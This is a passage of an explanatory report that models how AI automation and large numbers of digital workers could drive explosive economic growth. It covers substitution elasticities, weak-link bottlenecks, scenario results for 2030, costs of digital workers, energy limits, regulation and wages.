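These figures all assume an elasticity of 0.5. With *L* set to 1, the ceiling for any elasticity σ below 1 is 1/(1 − *f*) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives an equivalent formula. In its main example, which is the bottom-right entry in the table above, 10% of tasks are left to people, the elasticity is 0.5, and output rises a hundredfold.

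| Automated share | Ceiling at elasticity near 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.52 | None |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.66 | 2.04 | 4.16 | None |
| 50% | 2 | 2.69 | 4 | 16 | None |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| Share needed for sixteenfold output | 94% | 86% | 75% | 50% | Any |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is near zero, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *f*) times its original level, where *f* is the share of tasks AI can do. The only gain comes from moving people into the tasks AI can't do. At an elasticity of 1 there is no ceiling, and enough copies can make up for any missing ability, but the number needed could be enormous. With 30% of tasks automated, raising output sixteenfold would take copies equivalent to about 1,350 times the human workforce.

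Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily capital (machines, buildings and equipment) replaces labour in the United States. With 90% of tasks automated, the low end gives a ceiling of about 66 times today's output. The high end gives about 49 million times, a figure so large that the formula is no longer informative there.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue for an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They cite a review of many studies that puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these numbers as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on the tasks machines already do and also automate new tasks. Studies of capital and labour count both responses, so the elasticity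 between tasks must be lower.

Spending on computers is also evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

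The case for an elasticity below 1 is fairly strong, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it is 0.3 or 0.7, which makes an enormous difference to output once AI can do most tasks. The estimates also come from an economy in which the ratio of capital to labour changed gradually. Nobody has observed what happens when some kinds of work become a hundred times more plentiful within a few years. Substitution might get harder as the easy options run out, or easier as firms redesign their products around the cheap tasks.

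Erdil and Besiroglu considered their own calculation weaker than their other arguments for explosive growth. It assumes AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it can do, but they estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They also had no good evidence about what share of tasks people would still do. They noted that even a hundredfold increase in output might not bring explosive growth if it took long enough.

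### Capital, job changes and new tasks

The labour-only formula leaves out capital, which is harmless only if capital grows as fast as output. Owners of capital receive about 40% of American income. If the economy had only today's buildings, machines and power stations, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was also 0.5, then even unlimited copies that could do every job would raise output to only 2.5 times today's level. Sixteenfold output would need at least 6.4 times as much capital, in addition to the chips that run the copies. Building that much in a decade would be a huge undertaking, though digital workers could presumably help design and manage the work.

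The assumption that people change jobs freely is also optimistic. *GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation of automation, has one version in which people can move freely to any task and another in which they can never leave their original task. According to its documentation, the free-movement version may overstate the pace of AI's effects, because workers who are slow to move leave the tasks AI can't do short of labour. In the labour-only formula, stopping all movement lowers the maximum output multiple from 1/(1 − *f*)² to 1/(1 − *f*). AI that can do half of all tasks could then at most double output, rather than quadruple it.

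New tasks are harder to handle. Past automation created work that hadn't existed before, such as repairing computers. Suppose that for every two tasks AI took over, one new task that only people can do replaced an automated one. An AI that took over half of the original tasks would then do only a quarter of the current ones, and the ceiling would fall from 4 to 1.78. This calculation must be incomplete, because it makes new tasks look bad for output even though people usually invent new kinds of work to make something better. Jones and Tonetti ran into the same problem and solved it by keeping the list of tasks fixed and treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. A tractor guided by satellite, for example, is another way to till the soil.

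### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute. Their model includes capital, slow job changes and new tasks. They assume an elasticity of 0.5, which they trace to a study of three broad groups of occupations, though they note that other estimates are above 1.

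In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of American workers. It doesn't affect the tasks of other workers, such as builders, cleaners and drivers. Without AI, output would grow by 2% a year.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI could help with an estimated 14% of the economy's work and people used it for about 10% of that, or 1.4% of the total. The 14% comes from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work. The 10% is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. It is lower than the share of firms that use AI because most of those firms use it for only a few things. The values after mid-2026 are assumptions.

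| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
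| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30% of all work, which is almost half of today's cognitive work, and AI does 27% of all work by itself. Under the labour-only formula, automating 27% of work could raise output by at most about 90%, but Korinek and colleagues get a rise of only 32%. Their figure is lower because AI in their model roughly halves the cost of the work it does, whereas the ceiling assumes unlimited free copies. Investors also need time to supply the extra capital, and some of the people who lose their jobs produce nothing while they look for new ones.

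The result depends heavily on how readily investors supply capital. If they supplied any amount of it at the usual rate of return, output in the extreme scenario would be 43% higher than without AI. If they were much slower to respond than Korinek and colleagues assume, output would be 21% higher, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher.

In the model's extreme scenario, capital income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while total labour income is almost exactly the same, because labour gets a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Among workers, builders and cleaners gain about as much in total as office workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that moving 9% of GDP to office workers would restore their income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off, but they say no government has ever made transfers on that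 scale in response to a new technology.

The estimate that nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed depends heavily on how fast wages fall. In the model, half of any gap between the actual cognitive wage and the wage that would keep everybody employed closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6%, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages barely adjusted, their pay would barely fall, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

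Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they can't rule out any of them, so the 32% is not Anthropic's forecast. Growth of 15% in one country is also only about half of what the growth test requires for the whole world. Anthropic has an obvious interest in people believing that its products will matter this much, but the paper includes a scenario in which AI hardly matters, and readers can try their own inputs in an online version of the model.

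The paper also includes a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose answers Korinek and colleagues converted into inputs for the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with output 8.6% higher in 2030. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

The model stops at 2030 largely because it doesn't allow for rapid progress in robotics. Its division of workers suggests how far a purely cognitive AI could raise output. If AI did all the work in cognitive occupations, the automated share would be about 62%. The labour-only formula then gives a ceiling of 7.1 times today's output, enough for seven years of growth at Cotra's pace. Worldwide, the share is smaller. The roughly 1 billion knowledge workers are 28% of everyone employed, which would put the ceiling at a little under twice today's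 output. Knowledge workers earn more than average, so their share by value is higher, but probably still below 75%. Unless the elasticity is well above 0.5, a decade of explosive growth needs AI that can also do a lot of physical work.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies to it

The best-known low estimate is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs behind this and more than a dozen other estimates.

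Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could affect 20% of American work tasks. He assumed that automating 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years, and that AI would cut labour costs on them by 27%. Multiplying 4.6% by 27%, and then by labour's share of income, gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7%. He thought the true gain was probably below 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, and AI would save less on tasks where the right decision depends on context.

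Economists mostly accept this method. For small changes, the productivity gain is each task's cost saving multiplied by its share of the economy. Korinek and colleagues use the same approximation to explain their "substantial" scenario, in which 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 gives a productivity gain of about 3%. Output rises by more than that because cheap AI makes extra investment in capital worthwhile.

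Economists replying to Acemoglu have therefore concentrated on his inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth per year, almost ten times his figure. Their comparison of AI with electricity and the computer boom of the 1990s gave 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek had assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive. They estimated that cognitive work was about 60% of the economy, so they expected a total gain of 18%.

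Acemoglu's estimate that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years now looks too low. If people were already using AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, AI had reached nearly a third of that share in roughly the first two years, and adoption was still speeding up. The modest scenario is close to his estimate but on a faster schedule. By 2030, people use AI for 4% of work, the cost saving is about 26%, and total factor productivity has risen by 0.7%.

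His result assumes that AI's abilities stay roughly constant and concerns how far firms will adopt them, so it isn't a forecast of what a transformative model would do. Economists at the International Monetary Fund who adapted his method to Europe looked only five years ahead because, as Cunningham notes, the framework doesn't capture longer-term transformations.

*GATE* gives results at the opposite extreme. Cunningham quotes a statement that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This is compatible with the labour-only formula, which caps output at about double its starting level at that share, because output can grow quickly until it reaches the cap. At 20% a year, that would take just under four years. Growth could continue at that pace for longer only if AI kept learning new tasks, as it does in *GATE*.

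### Weak links, past and future

Jones and Tonetti call scarce tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits total output. Their simplest example is software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI did everything software now does, infinitely well and at no cost, GDP would rise by only about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3.

They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work infinitely well. If cognitive labour is a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3, they find that output rises by 18%. This is surprisingly little, partly because they assume that nothing else changes, so the 18% is better read as the gain before displaced workers find other jobs. If cognitive workers were half the labour force and all of them moved into the remaining jobs, a new calculation with the same elasticity and no extra capital gives a rise of 48%. Extra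 capital would raise it further.

Their historical evidence is more persuasive. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved at their actual rate but firms had never used them for any task that people still did in 1950. Most of the growth therefore came from using machines for new tasks. The gains from improving machines at a fixed set of tasks run out, much like the gains from running more copies of a model with fixed abilities.

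The weak point is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines had taken over in each decade, and they call the measurement "heroic". If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 87% figure depends on this measurement, though the general point about weak links doesn't.

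Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, letting automation speed up the discovery of ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy at that point.

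These dates are sensitive to details. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to an earlier March version of the paper, quotes that version as projecting output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. The 29 March version still includes a warning that the numbers may change. The reply attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints and AI researchers tend not to.

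In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor disagrees with him about how tightly growth will be constrained. The fastest scenario in the paper has growth of 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because automation will arrive sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Someone can expect earlier automation and still fully accept weak links. The dispute over timing is about how quickly the automated share of tasks will rise, which an elasticity measured from past data can't settle.

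Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links might delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers forward, because breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might barely affect growth, yet it could help a criminal hack the financial system.

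Jones and Tonetti doubt that the last human tasks will disappear soon. They think people will probably spend decades more sitting up with confused dementia patients, rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes. But growth could be explosive for quite some time even if a few jobs stayed human permanently. If people kept 5% of tasks forever, the labour-only ceiling would be about 72 times today's output at Jones and Tonetti's own elasticity of 0.3, and the economy would take 15 years to reach it at Cotra's pace.

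## How growth changes when AI can do nearly all tasks

The last few tasks that AI learns to do matter far more for growth than the first few. In the labour-only formula, with unlimited copies and an elasticity of 0.5, raising the automated share from 50% to 51% lifts the ceiling on output by about 4%. Raising the share from 98% to 99% quadruples the ceiling, and at 100% there is no ceiling. Once no essential task needs a person, output can grow with the number of chips instead of the number of people.

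No AI can do nearly all tasks yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organization's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Economists can therefore only model an economy run by AI that can do nearly all tasks, and their results depend heavily on which limits they include.

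### Workers that investment can multiply

In today's economy, people save part of what they produce and spend it on machines and buildings. Each new machine adds less output than the last, because the same number of people have to run them all. Extra output doesn't lead to more people, since families in rich countries tend to be small.

Digital workers remove this limit because a business can buy more of them. Suppose the hardware for one costs $30,000, and it produces $50,000 of output a year. If the owner spends 30% of that output on more hardware, every two digital workers pay for a third within a year. The workforce then grows by 50% a year, whatever its starting size. Denain and colleagues point out that chip makers can double the number of AI chips each year, which is impossible for the human population.

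Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy describes a similar loop in history. For thousands of years, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, people in richer countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, which broke the loop. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, more output would again mean more workers and more ideas.

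Whether growth merely becomes fast or keeps accelerating depends on returns to scale. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's report, Korinek considers what happens when all the inputs that investment can increase are doubled. If output less than doubles, growth fades unless something else sustains it. If output exactly doubles, growth continues at a steady rate, as in the $30,000 example. If output more than doubles, growth speeds up.

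In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes an economy that grows steadily. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of the supplementary work. Output then rises linearly with computing power and labour, and computing power drives the growth because it expands much faster than labour.

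Presumably, running power stations is bottleneck work and stand-up comedy is supplementary. If every comedian stayed human, the economy could keep doubling while the supply of human comedy stayed about the same. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work, such as dementia care and kindergarten teaching, are harder to classify. In their formula, every task is essential, so any task left to people eventually limits output. Restrepo's result holds only if people accept more of other things in place of more human care, and nobody knows how far they would.

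### The extra gain from training once

AI may also have increasing returns that human labour lacks, because a developer can train a model once and pass the improvement to every copy. Epoch AI turns this into a formula with two assumptions:

1. For a given model, twice as much computation for running it produces twice as much output, because twice as many copies can work.
2. A developer can trade training computation for running computation. If it uses a tenth as much for training, it needs 10^*c* times as much for running to get the same output.

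Together these make output proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *T* is the computation used for training and *I* the computation used for running. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Its example starts with 10^26 FLOP for each:

| Training computation | Running computation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
| 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 |
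| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 |

Doubling the training computation therefore quadruples output only if the running computation also doubles. If *c* were 0.5, doubling both would multiply output by 2.8.

Epoch AI also imagines an economy in which AI makes only chips, with half of the chips training models and the other half running them. Solving its equations with *c* = 1 shows growth accelerating, with the first four doublings of the chip stock taking 1.05, 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30 units of time. The stock becomes infinite after 3.14 units in total.

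The number of chips can't become infinite, so at least one of the example's assumptions must fail before then. Epoch AI notes that developers can trade training computation for running computation only over a few orders of magnitude. Any product also requires some minimum amount of computation, since a model can't write an original token with much less than one FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that increasing returns should last for "some number of doublings", but doesn't say how many. The example also assumes that twice as many workers make twice as many chips, however crowded the factories get, and leaves out any fall in the price of what AI produces.

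### How soon digital workers could outnumber people

Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI is 7 million digital workers. By a simple calculation made for this report, that number would pass the world's 3.6 billion human workers in about nine years if it doubled every year, or in about five if it grew 3.4-fold a year.

More recent growth rates are mostly faster than a doubling a year, though they measure different things. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Total installed computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the installed total will slow towards that rate.

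Arithmetic speed also understates how well newer chips can run agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Its capacity measure includes memory and communication between chips.

The table applies these rates to OpenAI's 7 million in October 2025 and to the middle estimate of 115 million for the world at the end of September 2026. All the times are new calculations.

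| Growth per year | Basis | Years from 7 million to 3.6 billion | Years from 115 million to 3.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Yearly doubling | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power of chips sold | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 3.4-fold | Close to growth of installed chips since 2022 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run agents | 4.1 | 2.3 |

The world estimate and the rates for chip sales and agent capacity imply that digital workers would outnumber human workers some time between early 2029 and mid-2030. A separate estimate suggests this is possible but perhaps a little early. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model as agents at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. If each frontier agent worked around the clock and did the work of four people, together they would do the work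 of about 130 to 680 million people. The growth rates in the table that are 2.5-fold or higher give 360 to 775 million digital workers at the end of 2027.

Better software could bring the date forward. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. But people tend to spend such savings on longer and harder tasks, an assumption built into the updated estimate for OpenAI.

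Any of these rates would be hard to pay for. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips has grown so quickly partly because investors have moved money into AI from elsewhere, which they can't do forever. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys about 32% more of it each year, spending must grow 1.9-fold a year. It would pass 20% of GDP around 2030, which is roughly the share Americans now invest in everything. After that, the number of chips could keep growing this fast only if the digital workers were raising output enough to pay for them.

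### What a digital worker can cost

Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap digital workers must be for the loop to pay for itself at an explosive rate. They deliberately leave out better technology and increasing returns. Their model has two inputs, workers and capital, and its parameters come from the American economy. People save a fixed share of output and spend it on more digital workers and more capital. If a digital worker does as much as an average American one, their condition for explosive growth implies the following formula:

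growth ≈ 30% × *s* × ($150,000/*c*)^0.7

Here *s* is the share of output that people save and *c* is the cost of a digital worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated *c* at $15,000. They assumed that human-level work needs 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, and that hardware costs what it did in 2023. With a saving rate of 20%, typical of a Western country, growth is 30% a year.

Only the $15,000 row in the next table is their own result. The other rows come from using different costs in the same formula, with the saving rate unchanged.

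| What one digital worker needs | Cost | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for 10^16 FLOP per second | $150,000 | 6% |
| Chips for 10^15 FLOP per second and a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% |
| The same, with three shifts sharing the robot | $48,000 | 13% |
| Chips for 10^15 FLOP per second | $15,000 | 30% |
| A $30,000 chip shared by 6.4 workers, as in the 115 million estimate | $4,700 | 68% |

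The last row gives very fast growth because language models seem to need much less computation than the brain for the same work. But the estimate counts only the cost of the chip, and buildings and power equipment would add a good deal to that. It also assumes that the AI workers can do every job, which today's models can't.

The cost of robots could undo most of this advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot for work such as spot welding at roughly $100,000. At that price, an economy in which each digital worker needed its own robot would grow by about 7% a year, which is very fast but far from explosive. If chips cost $4,700 per worker and three shifts shared each robot, a robot could cost at most about $30,000 for the economy to grow by 30% a year. That limit would be higher if many jobs needed no robot. Erdil and Besiroglu expect prices to fall as factories make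 more robots, but they don't try to predict how far. They also acknowledge that physical tasks might prove especially hard to automate, whatever the robots cost.

Their formula also leaves out wear and obsolescence. If capital and chips lost 30% of their value each year, people would have to save about 40% of output to get explosive growth, a saving rate some East Asian countries have reached. That loss is realistic for chips at least, since Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their cost estimate that a chip runs for only three years.

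### Energy, land and factories

Digital workers also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents in use around the start of 2026 required over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. At 6.4 digital workers per chip, 3.6 billion workers would need about 560 million H100-equivalents and 375 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the electricity the world generates now. Because the number of tokens per workday is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from 3% to a third.

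Running a digital workforce on a tenth of the world's electricity would take a lot of construction, but it isn't obviously impossible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Continued growth would be harder to power. If the workforce then doubled every 2.5 years, after about eight more years it would need as much electricity as the whole world uses today, unless chips became more efficient.

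Erdil and Besiroglu also consider how land and energy would ultimately limit growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, so if output needed land in fixed proportion, it could grow about 67-fold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30% a year. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, enough for about 26 years. Land and sunlight would therefore eventually stop explosive growth, but they wouldn't prevent it from starting.

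The speed of construction seems a more serious limit. Erdil and Besiroglu found that China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years, so 30% would be double its fastest growth. They think 30% growth is feasible with AI helping to build, and calculate that delays of a few years between investment and the resulting new capital would reduce growth only slightly. But a chip factory depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers, and one slow supplier can hold up all the others. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in computing, investment and energy could continue to 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

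*GATE* combines several of these limits in one simulation. The first part calculates how much computing power results from investment in chips, data centres and research. The second uses that computing power to calculate the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates the economy's output and how much of it is reinvested in AI. Expanding quickly costs extra, and energy limits and the heat from computation can slow progress. Users can also add an input, such as land, that investment can't increase.

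*GATE*'s basic setup is still optimistic. It assumes that a single planner chooses all investment for everyone's benefit and, in the basic version, knows exactly how AI will develop. Real investors would hesitate, and an optional version allows for their uncertainty. But *GATE* is too cautious in leaving out all technological progress outside AI itself, so AI-designed medicines or materials add nothing to growth.

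### Regulation and slow automation

Governments could limit growth by restricting the training of large models or reserving certain work for people. A rule that only people may judge court cases or supervise hospital treatment would have the same effect on growth as AI being unable to do those jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu nonetheless think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the wealth and military power at stake would tempt governments to allow AI. They expect regulation to work somewhat like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons but didn't stop it.

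Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the technology of the industrial revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled both out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But Britain was trying to stop foreigners from adopting a technology they wanted. A government that forbids its own hospitals to replace doctors has an easier job, especially if the doctors support the ban.

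The ban would also have to cover nearly every country. Suppose a region with 1% of world output allowed full automation and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. After about 20 years, the region would produce as much as the rest of the world. World growth would remain modest for most of that time, so even a very incomplete ban could delay explosive growth by a decade or more.

Automation might also spread slowly because some tasks need vastly more computation or data than others. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years, which is growth of about 12% a year. They consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible transition, which would mean growth of about 26% to 36% a year for the same rise. They add that automating tasks at a steady pace would produce most of the growth at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. This is a good argument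 if AI eventually does everything, but those large final gains would never come if automation stalled at 90% of tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu think each objection they assess is unlikely to block explosive growth by itself, but they still put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at only about even. Several modest doubts can add up to a large one, though Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the probabilities as if the doubts were independent. If the economy is very sensitive to bottlenecks, for example, regulation and unreliable AI both become more serious. They report that Davidson was more cautious, tentatively giving explosive growth this century a 30% chance, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

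### Whether history supports another tenfold jump

Davidson argues that because growth has already risen tenfold twice, from 0.03% to 0.3% and then to 3%, another rise to 30% shouldn't seem absurd. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) found this unconvincing because the size of the past jump depends on the early growth rate one starts from, and if growth was once zero, the jump was infinite. He thought history showed only that growth could rise by about three percentage points. Going from 3% to 30% would be a rise of 27 points, and no economy has come close to that.

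Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way and would have been wrong. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls 30% growth impossible, but it doesn't make 30% likely. The case for 30% has to rest on whether digital workers can do all the essential work and earn enough to pay for more copies of themselves.

Extrapolating the growth trend by itself gives ridiculous answers. The power law that Open Philanthropy fitted to 12,000 years of output reaches infinity by 2047. Korinek compares this with extrapolating the size of living things, which stayed tiny for billions of years and then quickly grew as large as dinosaurs. Continuing that trend would predict an animal tall enough to touch the moon.

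Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. In the survey that Davidson used, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the survey included no questions about advanced AI and gave growth figures only for the twentieth century.

Benjamin Jones was more open to a short burst, such as a decade of 30% annual growth, than to growth that stayed at that rate. A decade at 30% would multiply output by about 14, and a century by about 250 billion. A burst of a few years would be enough to pass the growth test.

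RAND's simulation gives much lower growth on average. It compares Agent World, where AI replaces people, with Tool World, where AI only assists them. Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, but Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, reports a median advantage of only 2.6 points, because a few runs with enormous growth raise the mean. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is about 3.6 times Tool World's. A steady 3.8-point advantage would produce a ratio of only about 2.1, so the extreme runs raise this figure considerably too.

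Some of the difference between the two worlds follows from the setup, because Tool World's growth depends by definition on the human population. How fast Agent World grows depends most on how many AI agents a given amount of computing power supports and how much people invest in computing. In about 2% of runs, Agent World has so little computing power and such inefficient agents that Tool World grows faster. Where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045, which is close to the growth test's threshold by itself. Sytsma treats the results as an upper bound because the simulation assumes that AI is safe and that its introduction goes smoothly.

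### Demand for what stays scarce

As AI makes some things cheap, people spend more of their money on whatever remains scarce. Benjamin Jones gives the example of travel. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding more cars wouldn't get anyone to work faster and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would need a new invention, which is one reason AI that can do research might matter more than AI that can only do existing jobs.

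This objection is weaker against AGI than against narrower systems, because AGI could work on a new bottleneck as soon as it appeared. It still applies to goods that no amount of work can multiply, such as houses by a particular lake. Demand could also limit growth, because digital workers don't buy consumer goods. Doubling the human population would double the number of people buying food and clothes, but if the digital workforce doubled, the same number of people would each have to consume twice as much, or the extra output would have to go into more chips and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but point out that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would by itself multiply output many times.

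Korinek thinks AI could take off while ordinary GDP shows little change. He imagines two islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy excellent services in return, but those services are only a small part of what the humans consume. The AI economy almost doubles every year while human GDP rises modestly, or even falls if the AIs' demand makes energy expensive. GDP would count new server farms as investment, but most of the energy and maintenance that AI uses as a cost of production. The growth test could therefore miss a transformation that was obvious to everyone living through it.

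### What happens to wages

Wages can rise for a long time while some work still requires people. If builders and nurses become the main bottleneck, employers will compete for them. This happens in the extreme scenario for 2030, where pay outside cognitive occupations is a third higher than it would be without AI. Workers lose this advantage once AI and robots can do the same work.

In the long run, according to Restrepo, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do that person's work. If a day's work takes 2 to 20 million tokens, and an H100 produces 40 million tokens a day and rents for $2 an hour, then the computing power to replace an hour of human work currently costs roughly 30 cents to $3. Even $3 is far below an ordinary wage in a rich country, although many people in poor countries earn less.

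Those figures use today's rental prices, but Restrepo's model values computing power by what it could earn doing something else. That value could rise a lot if demand outran supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argued in 2026 that a shortage was probably near, particularly for agents that work with long texts, and that it would raise the price of the most capable models. Expensive computing power would protect wages for a while. Doing work that is unusually hard to imitate would also protect people's wages for a while, because employers would need more computing power to replace them.

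Labour's share of income falls towards zero in Restrepo's model even if wages don't fall. Workers now receive about 60% of American income. If they earned the same total amount after output had risen a hundredfold, their share would be 0.6%, and nearly everything else would go to the owners of chips, robots, land and energy. Someone who owned none of these might live no better than today unless a government or an employer shared the gains.

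## How many copies would matter if they do AI research

Changing the world economy takes an enormous number of copies because the world's workforce is so large. AI research employs far fewer people. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading laboratories at around 10,000, and not all of them are researchers. OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would outnumber that staff by about 700 to 1.

Matching the AI labs' staff would take little hardware. At 2 to 20 million tokens per human workday, 10,000 digital workers would need 20 to 200 billion tokens a day, which 500 to 5,000 H100-equivalents could produce. If each worker used 190 million tokens a day, the amount OpenAI's researchers seem to pay for, they would need about 47,500 H100-equivalents in total. That is about 10% of what OpenAI used to run models in October 2025, and about 2% of the estimate for September 2026.

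The AI could also be fairly narrow. It would have to write programs, design experiments, interpret the results and judge which ideas were worth pursuing, but it wouldn't need a robot body or unrelated skills such as plumbing. It would be a PASTA for a single science. If it produced better AI, its successors might learn the skills it lacked, so it could start a take-off even if it had too few skills and too few copies to affect world growth directly.

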